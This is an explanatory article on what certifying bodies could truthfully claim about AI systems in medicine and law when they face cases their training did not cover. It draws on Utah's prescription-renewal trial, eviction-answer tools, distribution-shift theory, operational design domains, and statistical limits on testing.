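# Whether AI systems in law and medicine can be certified for situations their training did not cover

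## What a certificate claims about a doctor, a lawyer or a machine

An authority must check the training of doctors and lawyers before they can be licensed to treat patients or argue other people's cases in court, and the makers of all but the simplest medical devices must satisfy a regulator before selling them. AI systems now do some of the same work, such as sorting scans, drafting court papers and, in the American state of Utah, processing prescription renewals. Developers build and test these systems on past cases. A few of the new cases that patients and clients bring are *unfamiliar*, meaning that they differ from all those past cases in a way that could change how well the system performs. A certificate is a formal statement by an accountable body that a person, product or organisation meets a stated requirement, and it is far from obvious what such a body could truthfully state about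 unfamiliar cases.

### Two systems, and a case that each has not met

A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets can renew the prescription by answering an AI's questions on a website, then collect the tablets from a pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes a trial of such a system in the state. The company Doctronic may use AI to renew drugs on a list of 192 entries, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Its system may not start a new drug, alter a treatment or handle controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label, and the system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and about side effects, allergies, recent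 illness and every other medicine or supplement the patient takes, in case two of them interact.

Suppose researchers reported last week that apixaban, a blood thinner on the Utah list, causes dangerous bleeding in people who also take a certain common supplement. A patient who takes both asks for a renewal. This interaction is invented, but doctors do discover real ones years after a drug reaches the market.

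The other system helps tenants answer eviction suits. To evict a tenant, an American landlord usually has to sue, and the tenant then has a few days to file a written reply, called an *answer*. In California, the form asks the tenant to dispute the landlord's facts or choose from more than a dozen legal defences, and a tenant who files nothing can lose by default (CalMatters, 2024). According to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), more than half of the tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases in 2023 filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default. Nearly 92% of the landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of the tenants.

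Several groups are trying to fill that gap with software. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford course in which students built a prototype to find legal defects in a landlord's warning notice. They also wanted it to question the tenant and produce the California answer form. It was not ready for the public by the summer of 2026. The example used here is a finished version that takes in the tenant's papers and story, suggests defences, fills in the form and gives the tenant the deadline.

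For a legal AI system, an unfamiliar case is a statute that the legislature amended last week. In California, for example, the time to answer an eviction suit went from five days to ten on 1 January 2025, not counting weekends and court holidays (San Francisco Rent Board, *Unlawful Detainers will require a 10 day response starting January 1, 2025*). Staff of the Judicial Council of California (2024), which issues the state's court forms, asked it to revise a form between its scheduled meetings so that the form would not misstate the law on the day of the change. Ezel, a private company, sells AI-assisted help with the answer for $49. Its undated sales page, *File your eviction answer in 30 minutes, without a lawyer*, gives the old deadline of five court days. The page may be older than the amendment, and sales copy isn't evidence of what the company's AI would output, but a tenant who relied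 on the page now would have the wrong deadline.

The harm from an outdated deadline depends on whether the law has since lengthened or shortened it. In California, where the deadline is now longer, a tenant relying on the old one would rush, or give up on day seven believing the case already lost. Texas shortened its eviction timelines starting in January 2026, according to Click2Houston's *New Texas law targets squatters, but also reshapes evictions for renters* (2026), so a tenant there who trusts the old timetable may turn up too late.

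### Four ways of vouching

People use "certified", "licensed", "approved" and "accredited" almost interchangeably, and the differences matter here.

*Certification* here means the formal statement defined above. When the American Board of Internal Medicine certifies a physician in a specialty, it states that the physician has met its standard for that specialty. A doctor without the certificate may still practise, though some hospitals will not take them on.

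A *licence* is legal permission to provide a service that the law otherwise forbids. A doctor needs one from the state. In most American states only lawyers may give legal advice to tenants facing eviction, as Law360 noted when the supreme courts of Arizona and Utah waived that restriction for trained housing advocates. Authorities often require some form of certification before granting a licence, but they are not required to. State and federal law do not ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so Utah's officials agreed not to enforce certain state rules against Doctronic for twelve months. Doctronic therefore has limited permission without a certificate, and under the agreement this "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI.

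*Product approval* is a regulator's permission to sell a product for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let more than 1,000 AI tools onto the market in this way, most of them for narrow tasks, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. Software that picks out high-risk spots on lung scans is typical. (The agency's own word for most of these is "cleared".)

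Finally, *accreditation* concerns an organisation. When the Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits an American medical school, it judges the school fit to train doctors without examining any of the graduates.

American doctors complete an accredited degree, pass national examinations and work for a period under supervision, according to Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Once they are licensed, each hospital decides which procedures they may perform there, and a state board can suspend them. In most states, lawyers finish law school and pass the bar examination and a character review before a court admits them. The manufacturer of a medical device states its intended use and gives the regulator evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use, often by comparing it with a product already on sale.

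These permissions vary widely in scope. A doctor who qualified in 2010 could lawfully treat Covid-19 ten years later, although no exam had covered it. The law leaves the doctor to notice when a case is unusual, read up on it or ask a colleague, and answer to the board if things go badly. A lung-scan classifier is cleared only for its intended use, so its clearance would not cover a hospital that used it on heart scans. The prescription system falls between the two, because it does part of a doctor's job but may not stop at an unusual case as a doctor tends to.

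### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Some automated tools raise this difficulty only mildly. Another team in the Stanford course built a screener for people in Oklahoma who want to clear their criminal records. Hagan and Al Haider report that its core is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that encodes the state's statutes. A lawyer can trace any record through the tree and see what the result will be. If the legislature amends a statute, someone can edit the corresponding branch.

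Machine learning starts from the other end, with examples. Consider the lung-scan classifier. Underneath, it is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. A training program feeds in a scan, compares the function's output with the answer that doctors gave, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times. Write xᵢ for the i-th scan, yᵢ for its correct label, and f for the function with parameters θ. Training searches for values of θ that make this average small:

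(1/n) × Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The sum covers only the n training examples, but the finished function gives an output for any scan, including one from a new type of scanner or from a patient with a single lung. Two versions of the software can agree on every training example and still give different outputs for a new patient. The parameters determine those outputs, but no programmer chose the outputs and no document lists them, so someone has to run the software on an unusual scan to find out what it does.

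The method works as well as it does because functions trained this way usually do well on new inputs that resemble the old ones. Engineers call the range of cases that the training data represent, with their frequencies, the *training distribution*. The blood-thinner patient shows that resemblance can mislead. This patient's record looks like those of hundreds of earlier patients who took the same drug and supplement, and whose doctors renewed the prescription every time. The examples therefore support renewing it, which has been the wrong answer since last week.

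Today, both running examples would most likely be built on a *language model*. Developers train such a model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, one small piece at a time. They then train it further, on demonstrations and on scores for its attempts, to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as a search engine. Training adjusts its parameters gradually, much as it does for the lung-scan classifier. But the classifier accepts one kind of image and picks from a short list of labels, so a tester can count its mistakes, while a language model accepts nearly any text and can reply with nearly any text. The same model may explain a side effect and draft a court paper. Bressman and colleagues argue that this breadth strains a system of device regulation built around narrow tools. Responsibility is also divided, as Penn LDI points out, because one company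 may build the underlying model, a second may adapt it and a third may add plug-ins.

A language model also works from the text it is given, which can help or hurt in an unfamiliar case. If the eviction system looks up the current statute before it drafts, it may get right a deadline that changed last week, even though its training ended a year ago. But in the Stanford course, a chatbot that interviewed disabled tenants and drafted letters to their landlords could lose an early request, such as permission for an emotional support animal, once the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once. It still produced a fluent, professional letter, but the letter left out the request.

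Builders can mix the two approaches. The students who worked on eviction notices began with fixed pattern-matching rules but could not get past an accuracy of around 20%. They had more promising results with a language model tied to a written rubric. For each defect, the rubric gives the governing statute, the exact conditions for raising a flag and the words the model must quote from the notice as evidence. The law is then written in a document that a lawyer can correct, but somebody has to remember to correct it, and the model still relies on learned behaviour to read the notice.

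### What a certifying body could claim

A body that certifies one of these systems might make at least four claims about unfamiliar cases, and each can be false in a different way.

The boldest is the *performance claim* that the system will do well on unfamiliar cases. For the eviction system, this would mean correct answers under statutes that no developer had seen. If the body means every case, one wrong answer refutes the claim. More plausibly, it means a rate, such as at least 95 sound answers in 100, and the claim is false if the true rate is lower. That rate depends on which unfamiliar cases are counted, so the body would have to specify them.

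A more cautious body could make a *bounded-shift claim*, that the system will do well as long as cases differ from the tested ones only in stated ways and by stated amounts. It might promise the same error rate for patients up to ten years older than those in the tests, or for tenants in any California county under the law as it stood on a given date. The claim holds only within a *certified scope*, the tasks, users, settings and conditions to which the certificate applies, so only poor results within that scope make it false. The wording of the limits therefore determines which cases are covered. If the limits mention only age, drug and dose, the blood-thinner patient is covered, and a pattern of bad renewals for such patients would count against the claim. If they also require that medical knowledge has not changed since the tests, the certificate does not cover that patient.

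The *handover claim* is that the system will recognise the cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person, which is known as *escalation*. It does not guarantee right answers to hard cases. Doctronic's system must refer a case to a physician when, for instance, its complexity exceeds a preset threshold or the information conflicts. The claim fails when the system goes ahead with a case it should have passed on, however confident or polished the output. It arguably also fails if the case goes to nobody who can act in time, as when a tenant is told to consult a lawyer on the afternoon of the deadline. A system could meet the claim by escalating everything, so a useful version also needs a limit on how many routine cases the system sends on.

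The *oversight claim* is that the organisation responsible for the system will detect failures, correct them and answer for them. In Utah, the plan is for physicians to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients keep their right to sue. The students on the eviction-notice project argued that a tool with 70% accuracy and compulsory attorney review might be safer than one with 95% accuracy and no review, though their figures were only illustrative.

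An oversight claim can be true even if a patient is harmed. It is false if failures go unnoticed, if staff notice them but don't change the system, or if the organisation escapes responsibility for them. The claim must also state how quickly staff must notice failures, because sampling is slow to find rare errors. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, they have a 95% chance of missing a single bad one. The chance of catching at least one exceeds 50% only after 14 bad renewals (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), assuming the reviewing physician knows about the new drug interaction.

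A single patient's case can count against some of these claims but not others. Suppose the system renews the blood thinner on Monday. On Friday a physician checking that week's sample recognises the danger and phones the patient, and the company blocks the combination for everyone and reports the error to the state. The case counts against both the performance claim and the handover claim, because the system gave a bad answer and failed to escalate. It doesn't count against the oversight claim if four days was within the time the organisation had promised, even though the patient has been taking the tablets since Monday. Whether it counts against the bounded-shift claim depends on whether the people who drafted the limits thought to exclude new medical discoveries.

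## What makes a situation one that training did not cover

The drafters need names for the ways new cases can differ from old ones before they can write limits that would exclude the blood-thinner patient. They can take some from statistics, where X is an input, such as a scan or a tenant's account of a dispute, and Y is the correct answer, such as a diagnosis or the right defence. P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y) is how often each answer is correct. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. P(X|Y) is how likely each input is when a given answer is correct. A *distribution shift* is a difference in any of these between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it is used on.

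### Inputs, frequencies, answers and categories

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. For the eviction tool, the shift might be from typed notices in training to handwritten ones in use, since the law requires the same things of both.

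A new scanner often changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X). Suppose the old machine showed healthy tissue at a brightness of 100 and tumours at 150, and the new one makes everything 50 points brighter. A brightness of 150 used to mean a tumour and now means healthy tissue. Butler and colleagues give an invented example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital with different monitors. Reweighting the data to correct for the different mix of inputs hardly helps, because the same readings now mean something else, so the investigators need to recalibrate the measurements. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes such cases by adding a third quantity, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. A new scanner changes P(X|Z), the image that a given body produces, while the bodies stay the same.

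In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. For example, a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 100 patients in 1,000 are sick, it flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half of its flags are correct. If only 10 in 1,000 are sick, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Something similar can happen when tenants tell the eviction tool that they never received the landlord's notice. Some of them did receive it and have forgotten. If landlords deliver notices more carefully and fewer go missing, the same statement is less likely to lead to a good defence.

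*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answers for the same inputs, so P(Y|X) differs although P(X) does not. The blood-thinner patient is one example, and Butler and colleagues mention another, the revised definition of sepsis. The definition used to rely on signs of inflammation and now relies on failing organs, so the same patient's record can carry a different label.

Legislatures make such changes on fixed dates. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, describe a German tenant who objects by email, in February 2025, to the termination of a lease. Before 1 January 2025 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. Courts can also make such changes by *overruling* an earlier decision, which means rejecting it when it would otherwise have governed the case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*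 (2025) describes a new dispute that resembles two rulings of the same supreme court, an early one for the plaintiff and a later one for the defendant. The later ruling overrules the earlier one, which is no longer binding. A model trained only on examples from before the later ruling would wrongly favour the plaintiff.

A different jurisdiction also changes the answers, as when a Texan tenant brings a Californian's exact facts to a tool built for California. The type of shift depends on what X includes. If the tool records only the facts, the move to Texas is a concept shift. If it also records the state, the right answer for those facts in Texas was always the Texan one, and the move is a covariate shift into a region where the developers had no examples, which leaves the tenant no better off.

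Finally, Y may take a value that it never took in training, which *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) calls *open-set label shift*. The International Classification of Diseases had no code for Covid-19 until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier patients under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A classifier that learned from those records could not have output "Covid-19". In Ukraine, the invasion of 2022 brought martial law and new offences such as collaboration with the enemy. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) sorts 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from 2008 to 2026 by whether the claim was granted, partly granted or dismissed. All three outcomes existed throughout, but some wartime grounds for dismissal appear nowhere in the pre-war decisions. Those dismissals therefore give Y a new value only if Y records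 the ground and not just the outcome.

Papers also use the terms inconsistently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of new categories "semantic shift", whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies it as label shift. In a certificate of good results "under label shift", the term could therefore refer to a changed mix of known diseases or the appearance of an unknown one.

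Real changes are seldom this pure. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on sharp research scans, mostly of younger men, and then used in hospitals with ordinary scanners on older men. The scanner and the population change together, and the model may have learned a false link between image quality and cancer risk. Butler and colleagues judge that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. Even the simple example of older patients may not be a pure shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues against assuming that P(Y|X) stays fixed when the patients change, because an unmeasured factor may affect both the inputs and the outcome. Older patients may, for instance, take more supplements than their records show. A bounded-shift claim that covers "patients up to ten years older" rests on the assumption that no such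 factor matters.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

A patient may have heart failure, gout and chronic kidney disease. All three are common, and any large medical dataset includes many cases of each. But the water tablets that doctors prescribe for heart failure can bring on gout, and the usual anti-inflammatory painkillers for gout can worsen both the heart failure and the kidney disease. Testers cannot check every such combination. The 192 entries on Utah's drug list alone make 18,336 possible pairs and more than 1.1 million possible sets of three.

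Whether this patient counts as covered depends on whether the right answer for the combination of diseases follows from the right answers for each one. Familiarity with each complaint is enough for someone with short sight, hay fever and athlete's foot. But the heart patient's treatments interact, and examples of each disease alone do not show how, so the case is uncovered unless the training or test cases included the interaction. This rule is hard to apply because only someone who knows the medicine can tell which sets of diseases conflict. The same problem arises in law, for example when a tenant in subsidised housing has also filed for bankruptcy and separate bodies of rules limit what the landlord may do.

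A language model might still handle the heart patient's case correctly by reasoning from textbook passages about each drug. Calling the case uncovered means only that the evidence doesn't show whether the system would fail on it.

### Training data, tests and certified scope

When people say that a system "wasn't trained for that", they may mean that the situation is outside the training data, outside what the tests sampled, or outside the certified scope. A situation can be outside almost any combination of these and inside the rest. The table treats both running examples as if some body had certified them, one to renew prescriptions and the other to help with Californian evictions.

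| Case | In the training data? | Sampled by the tests? | Within the certified scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of a common blood-pressure tablet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First prescription of the same tablet | Yes, in medical texts | No | No, renewals only |
| Eviction in Texas | Yes, in legal texts | No | No, California only |
| Californian eviction under a statute amended after training ended | No | Yes, if testers wrote new questions | Yes |
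| Apixaban with the supplement, after last week's discovery | Only with the old answer | No | Yes, unless the scope excludes new findings |

The case in the last row is the dangerous one, because the scope permits it but neither the data nor the tests cover it. Aviation engineers sometimes narrow the learned model's scope to prevent this. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) describes a component that must handle take-offs from airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level. There are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers confine the learned model to sea level and above and leave the rest to other parts of the component.

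Deciding whether training covered a situation requires knowing what the training data contained. The developer of a lung-scan classifier can inspect the scans it was trained on, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of most language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the questions and the list of companies had changed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

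The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that this duty exists mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights, and that the Act does not ask for technical detail. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it collected. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Each version covers a particular period, so a reader cannot tell from these summaries whether the training data included an amended statute or only the earlier text. The first filings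 under California's own disclosure law, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were just as general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

Full disclosure of training data would be of limited help, because it is unclear when data counts as containing a case. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that were worded differently from test questions but that a model could learn enough from to solve them. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another, although they searched only 1% of the data from the main stage of training. No standard filter for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of the matching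 pairs.

The same researchers then trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of half the questions in a reasoning test. Its score rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a related test, but that test was so hard that the model scored near chance. Training on passages that only resembled the questions made almost no difference. These results concern code and puzzles, but medicine must have equivalents too, such as an old case report, in another language, of a patient with the same conflict between drugs. A certifier who searched the training data for the wording of the new case would not find the report.

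### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar problem and use an *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions under which an automated system is meant to work safely, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. It lists the permitted range of each parameter and the relations between parameters, because the tightest turn a car can safely make, for example, depends on its speed. Aviation has adopted the idea. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, the domain covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it and speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound.

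Experts usually write these descriptions early in a project, and they leave things out. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so either the design was never meant for them or somebody forgot a requirement. An omission can also make the domain too broad. Kaakai and colleagues call data a *novelty* if they fall inside the domain as written but would have fallen outside it had the engineers listed one more parameter. The blood-thinner patient is a novelty, and the missing parameter is the state of medical knowledge.

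Some engineers try to fill the gaps from recorded data. In the method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded condition xᵢ contributes a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded point and fades towards 0 with distance. The scores combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

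A new condition x counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The engineers use held-out recorded conditions to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most, say, 10% of such conditions.

A single outline around all the recorded points takes in too much. Using data for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, Christensen and colleagues removed every record from one region and drew the tightest outline without dents around the rest. It enclosed 54.7% of test points from the emptied region. Their own method let in 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied the removed records as counterexamples. A scope that lists an age range and a set of permitted diagnoses is even looser than the outline, and it would admit the patient with heart failure, gout and kidney disease without anyone having considered the combination. Christensen and colleagues' method can also exclude too much.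 At the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% of the sampled conditions that belonged to the domain, because the recorded flights had never reached large parts of it.

It also has a limitation that matters more for medicine, which Christensen and colleagues state. The result shows where the data are dense but not which conditions are safe. The blood-thinner patient, for example, is in a very dense region of the data.

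An operational design domain can largely be defined for a clinic when the task is narrow. Utah's drug list, with its fixed renewal periods and its ban on controlled substances, is already a rough one, and a device maker's declared intended use serves a similar purpose. Defining the domain is harder when its parameters depend on who records them. Butler and colleagues point out that two clinicians may score the same patient differently on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, and that patients report their own weight and height less accurately than a clinic measures them. The same written range then covers different patients in different places.

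The conditions of a court case are even harder to specify. Written law is manageable, since statutes have dates of enactment, amendment and repeal, and a scope can be defined as "California eviction law as of 1 January 2025". Courts' interpretations of that law are harder to pin down. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal database would have to track the operative meaning of a rule by court, chamber, procedure, territory, force as precedent and affected parties, and that builders of legal search tools have not yet worked out how. A lawsuit also has an opponent who, unlike the weather an aircraft flies in, can deliberately look for gaps in what the system covers. A landlord's lawyer, for example, may well look for an argument that the tenant's software cannot answer. A certifying body could probably describe the conditions for filing one form in one state, but hardly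 those of a lawyer's whole practice.

### A working definition

A single case can be unfamiliar with almost no distribution shift, which is a change across many cases. The first patient with a new disease, for example, barely changes any statistic. The distribution can also shift without any individual patient being unfamiliar. This happens when a known disease becomes rarer, and a classifier that flags a patient as having it is then much less likely to be right.

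Every case is also new in some respect, but the difference may not matter. A surname that appears nowhere in the training data doesn't make a patient's case unfamiliar, because the name has no bearing on the treatment. A new scanner might matter, so someone has to check whether it does.

An unfamiliar case can also look ordinary, and a model can get a familiar one wrong. Prior and colleagues describe a German police officer who, in March 2017, ordered a blood sample from a driver without asking a judge who was available. That was unlawful until an amendment took effect in August 2017, and a court reviewing the order today must still apply the old rule. The old wording had been public for years, so training data very probably included it. Yet the models in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) picked the right version of a law more than 70% of the time when the newer one applied and less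 than 25% of the time when the older one did. Restricting a certificate to familiar cases would not necessarily prevent such errors.

An *unfamiliar case* differs from the training and test cases in a way that could affect performance. The difference may be in the input, in a combination of familiar parts, in the correct answer, or in a category that did not exist before. This definition does not depend on the certified scope, so an unfamiliar case can fall well within it. If the training data are secret, a certifying body can compare a case only with the tests, and must treat whatever they did not sample as possibly unfamiliar.

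## What tested cases can prove about untested ones

A certifying body that treats every unsampled case as possibly unfamiliar is being cautious. A sceptic would go further and deny that it can promise good results on such cases at all. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate needs evidence.
2. The evidence consists of cases that somebody has examined.
3. Nothing follows from those cases about any others without an assumption that links them.
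4. For unfamiliar cases, nobody has verified that assumption.
5. So nobody is justified in claiming, without conditions, that the system will do well on unfamiliar cases.

The conclusion rules out only the performance claim, since a bounded-shift claim comes with conditions and an oversight claim allows for mistakes.

Predicting how a system will handle untested cases from its results on tested ones requires an assumption that links the two. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. For example, somebody could add one line to the prescription system that makes it approve every request from a patient born on 29 February. A test on 250 random patients has about an 84% chance of including nobody with that birthday, in which case the original and altered systems would produce identical results. A clinic would then need other evidence, such as the code,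 to find out which system it had bought.

It is more doubtful that tested cases are the only evidence, or that their link to unfamiliar cases can never be verified. But even where that link holds perfectly, tested cases prove less than one might expect.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers draw cases at random from the same stream that the system will serve, and each case is independent of the others. If the system's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

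(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call this a 95% confidence bound. It is roughly 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The first stage of Utah's trial has 250 patients. If the system handles all of them without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2%. But if 2% of patients are unlike anyone in the training data or earlier tests, only about 5 of the 250 are unfamiliar, and the bound for those patients alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A system that never fails on familiar patients but fails on 30% of unfamiliar ones has a 22% chance of handling all 250 without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate among unfamiliar patients is under 1% requires 299 of them without a failure, which means testing about 15,000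 patients in all.

The overall error rate also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Take a system that is wrong in 1% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Calculation | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% | 6.8% |

The overall rate more than quadruples, although the system is no worse at either type of case. A new statute that affects many tenants could cause such a jump overnight.

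The 299 patients would also have to be a random sample of the unfamiliar patients who will turn up later. Testers can seek out people with rare combinations of diseases, but they can't recruit anyone affected by a drug interaction that researchers will discover next year. It is also hard to ensure that the cases are independent. Patients who all attend one clinic and take the same two drugs provide much less evidence than the same number of patients from across the state.

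For the most dangerous systems, even ideal testing takes too long. Designers of aircraft controls may aim for a failure probability of one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to confirm that figure for a ten-hour flight. It assumes a constant chance of failure on each input, which favours the tester. A system that just meets the target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester would wait about 1.14 million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

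Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test, as the two engineers acknowledge. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Prescription renewals are closer to that pace than to the pace of flight control. But the 16 days cover only the computing, and someone must also establish the right answer to every test case.

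A clean record is also weak evidence of how long the clean run will last. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean cases the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half when n is large. A more optimistic starting assumption gives a higher chance, but the increase comes from that assumption rather than from the test results.

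In the 1980s Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, began asking how Airbus had turned a requirement of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights into a claim of fact. Strigini (2025), his longtime collaborator, told the story at a workshop and drew the lesson that writing out the argument formally can show that a claim is outlandish, and that a more modest version may survive if someone collects the evidence the argument turns out to need. He also remarked on how safe scheduled air travel has been, so a system can evidently be very reliable even though nobody could have proved it by testing beforehand.

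### When the cases come from somewhere else

A hospital may buy a system that its developers tested on another hospital's patients, so that the test cases and the later ones come from different distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier with two possible answers can do after such a move. Write S for the source, where labelled cases are plentiful, T for the target, where the system will work, and h for the classifier. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the bound is:

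error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error, error_S(h), is the failure rate that ordinary tests estimate.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Two classifiers that the same training method could have produced may disagree more often in one setting than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate across all such pairs. Computing it doesn't require the right answers, so a hospital can estimate it from unlabelled records.

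The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, which is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that any one classifier of that type can achieve. If one classifier does well in both settings, λ is small. With a source error of 2%, a half-divergence of 5% and a λ of 3%, the error in the new setting is at most 10%.

The invented discovery about apixaban shows how much can depend on λ. Suppose the system had an error rate of 1% before the discovery and 5% of patients take the drug with the supplement. The same patients come in before and after, so the divergence is zero. But a classifier that gives the patients on both the same output throughout is wrong about them either before the discovery or after it, so λ is 5% even if the classifier is right about everyone else. The bound is therefore 6%, and the system's error rate rises to 6% because it keeps renewing the drug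 for these patients. A certifier who had assumed λ was negligible would have set the bound at 1%.

Nobody can measure λ without right answers from the new setting, because its definition includes an error rate there. A certifier with enough of those answers could test the system on the new cases directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, which is reasonable in their example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, since people mostly agree on what counts as spam. The assumption is harder to justify for a system that moves from California to Texas and answers questions about eviction deadlines, because the two states set different ones.

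The allowance for sampling error is another obstacle. It grows with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of a given type can label in every possible combination. With a dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled records from each setting, the allowance alone is about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence, and large neural networks have far higher dimensions. The theorem helps identify what a safe move depends on, but it will rarely produce a number useful for certification.

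### Models that tie in testing

Two models with the same test score can also behave differently in a new setting. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The models shared one design and one set of data and differed only in the random numbers that started the final stage of training. On the standard test of 3,712 images, their scores were close. On 287 images from a type of camera not used in training, the scores spread out by more than the smaller sample could easily explain. Two of the models gave probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in trustworthiness on the new one.

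D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests. They distinguish this from flaws that come from patterns in the training data. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any model that scored well on similar pictures would tend to use it, and a certifier could look for it. When a process is underspecified, the flaw varies from one training run to the next, so a hospital could get a fairer or less fair model by luck. Ten skin-condition models trained by the same process differed in their accuracy on one skin type by more than sampling noise would readily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

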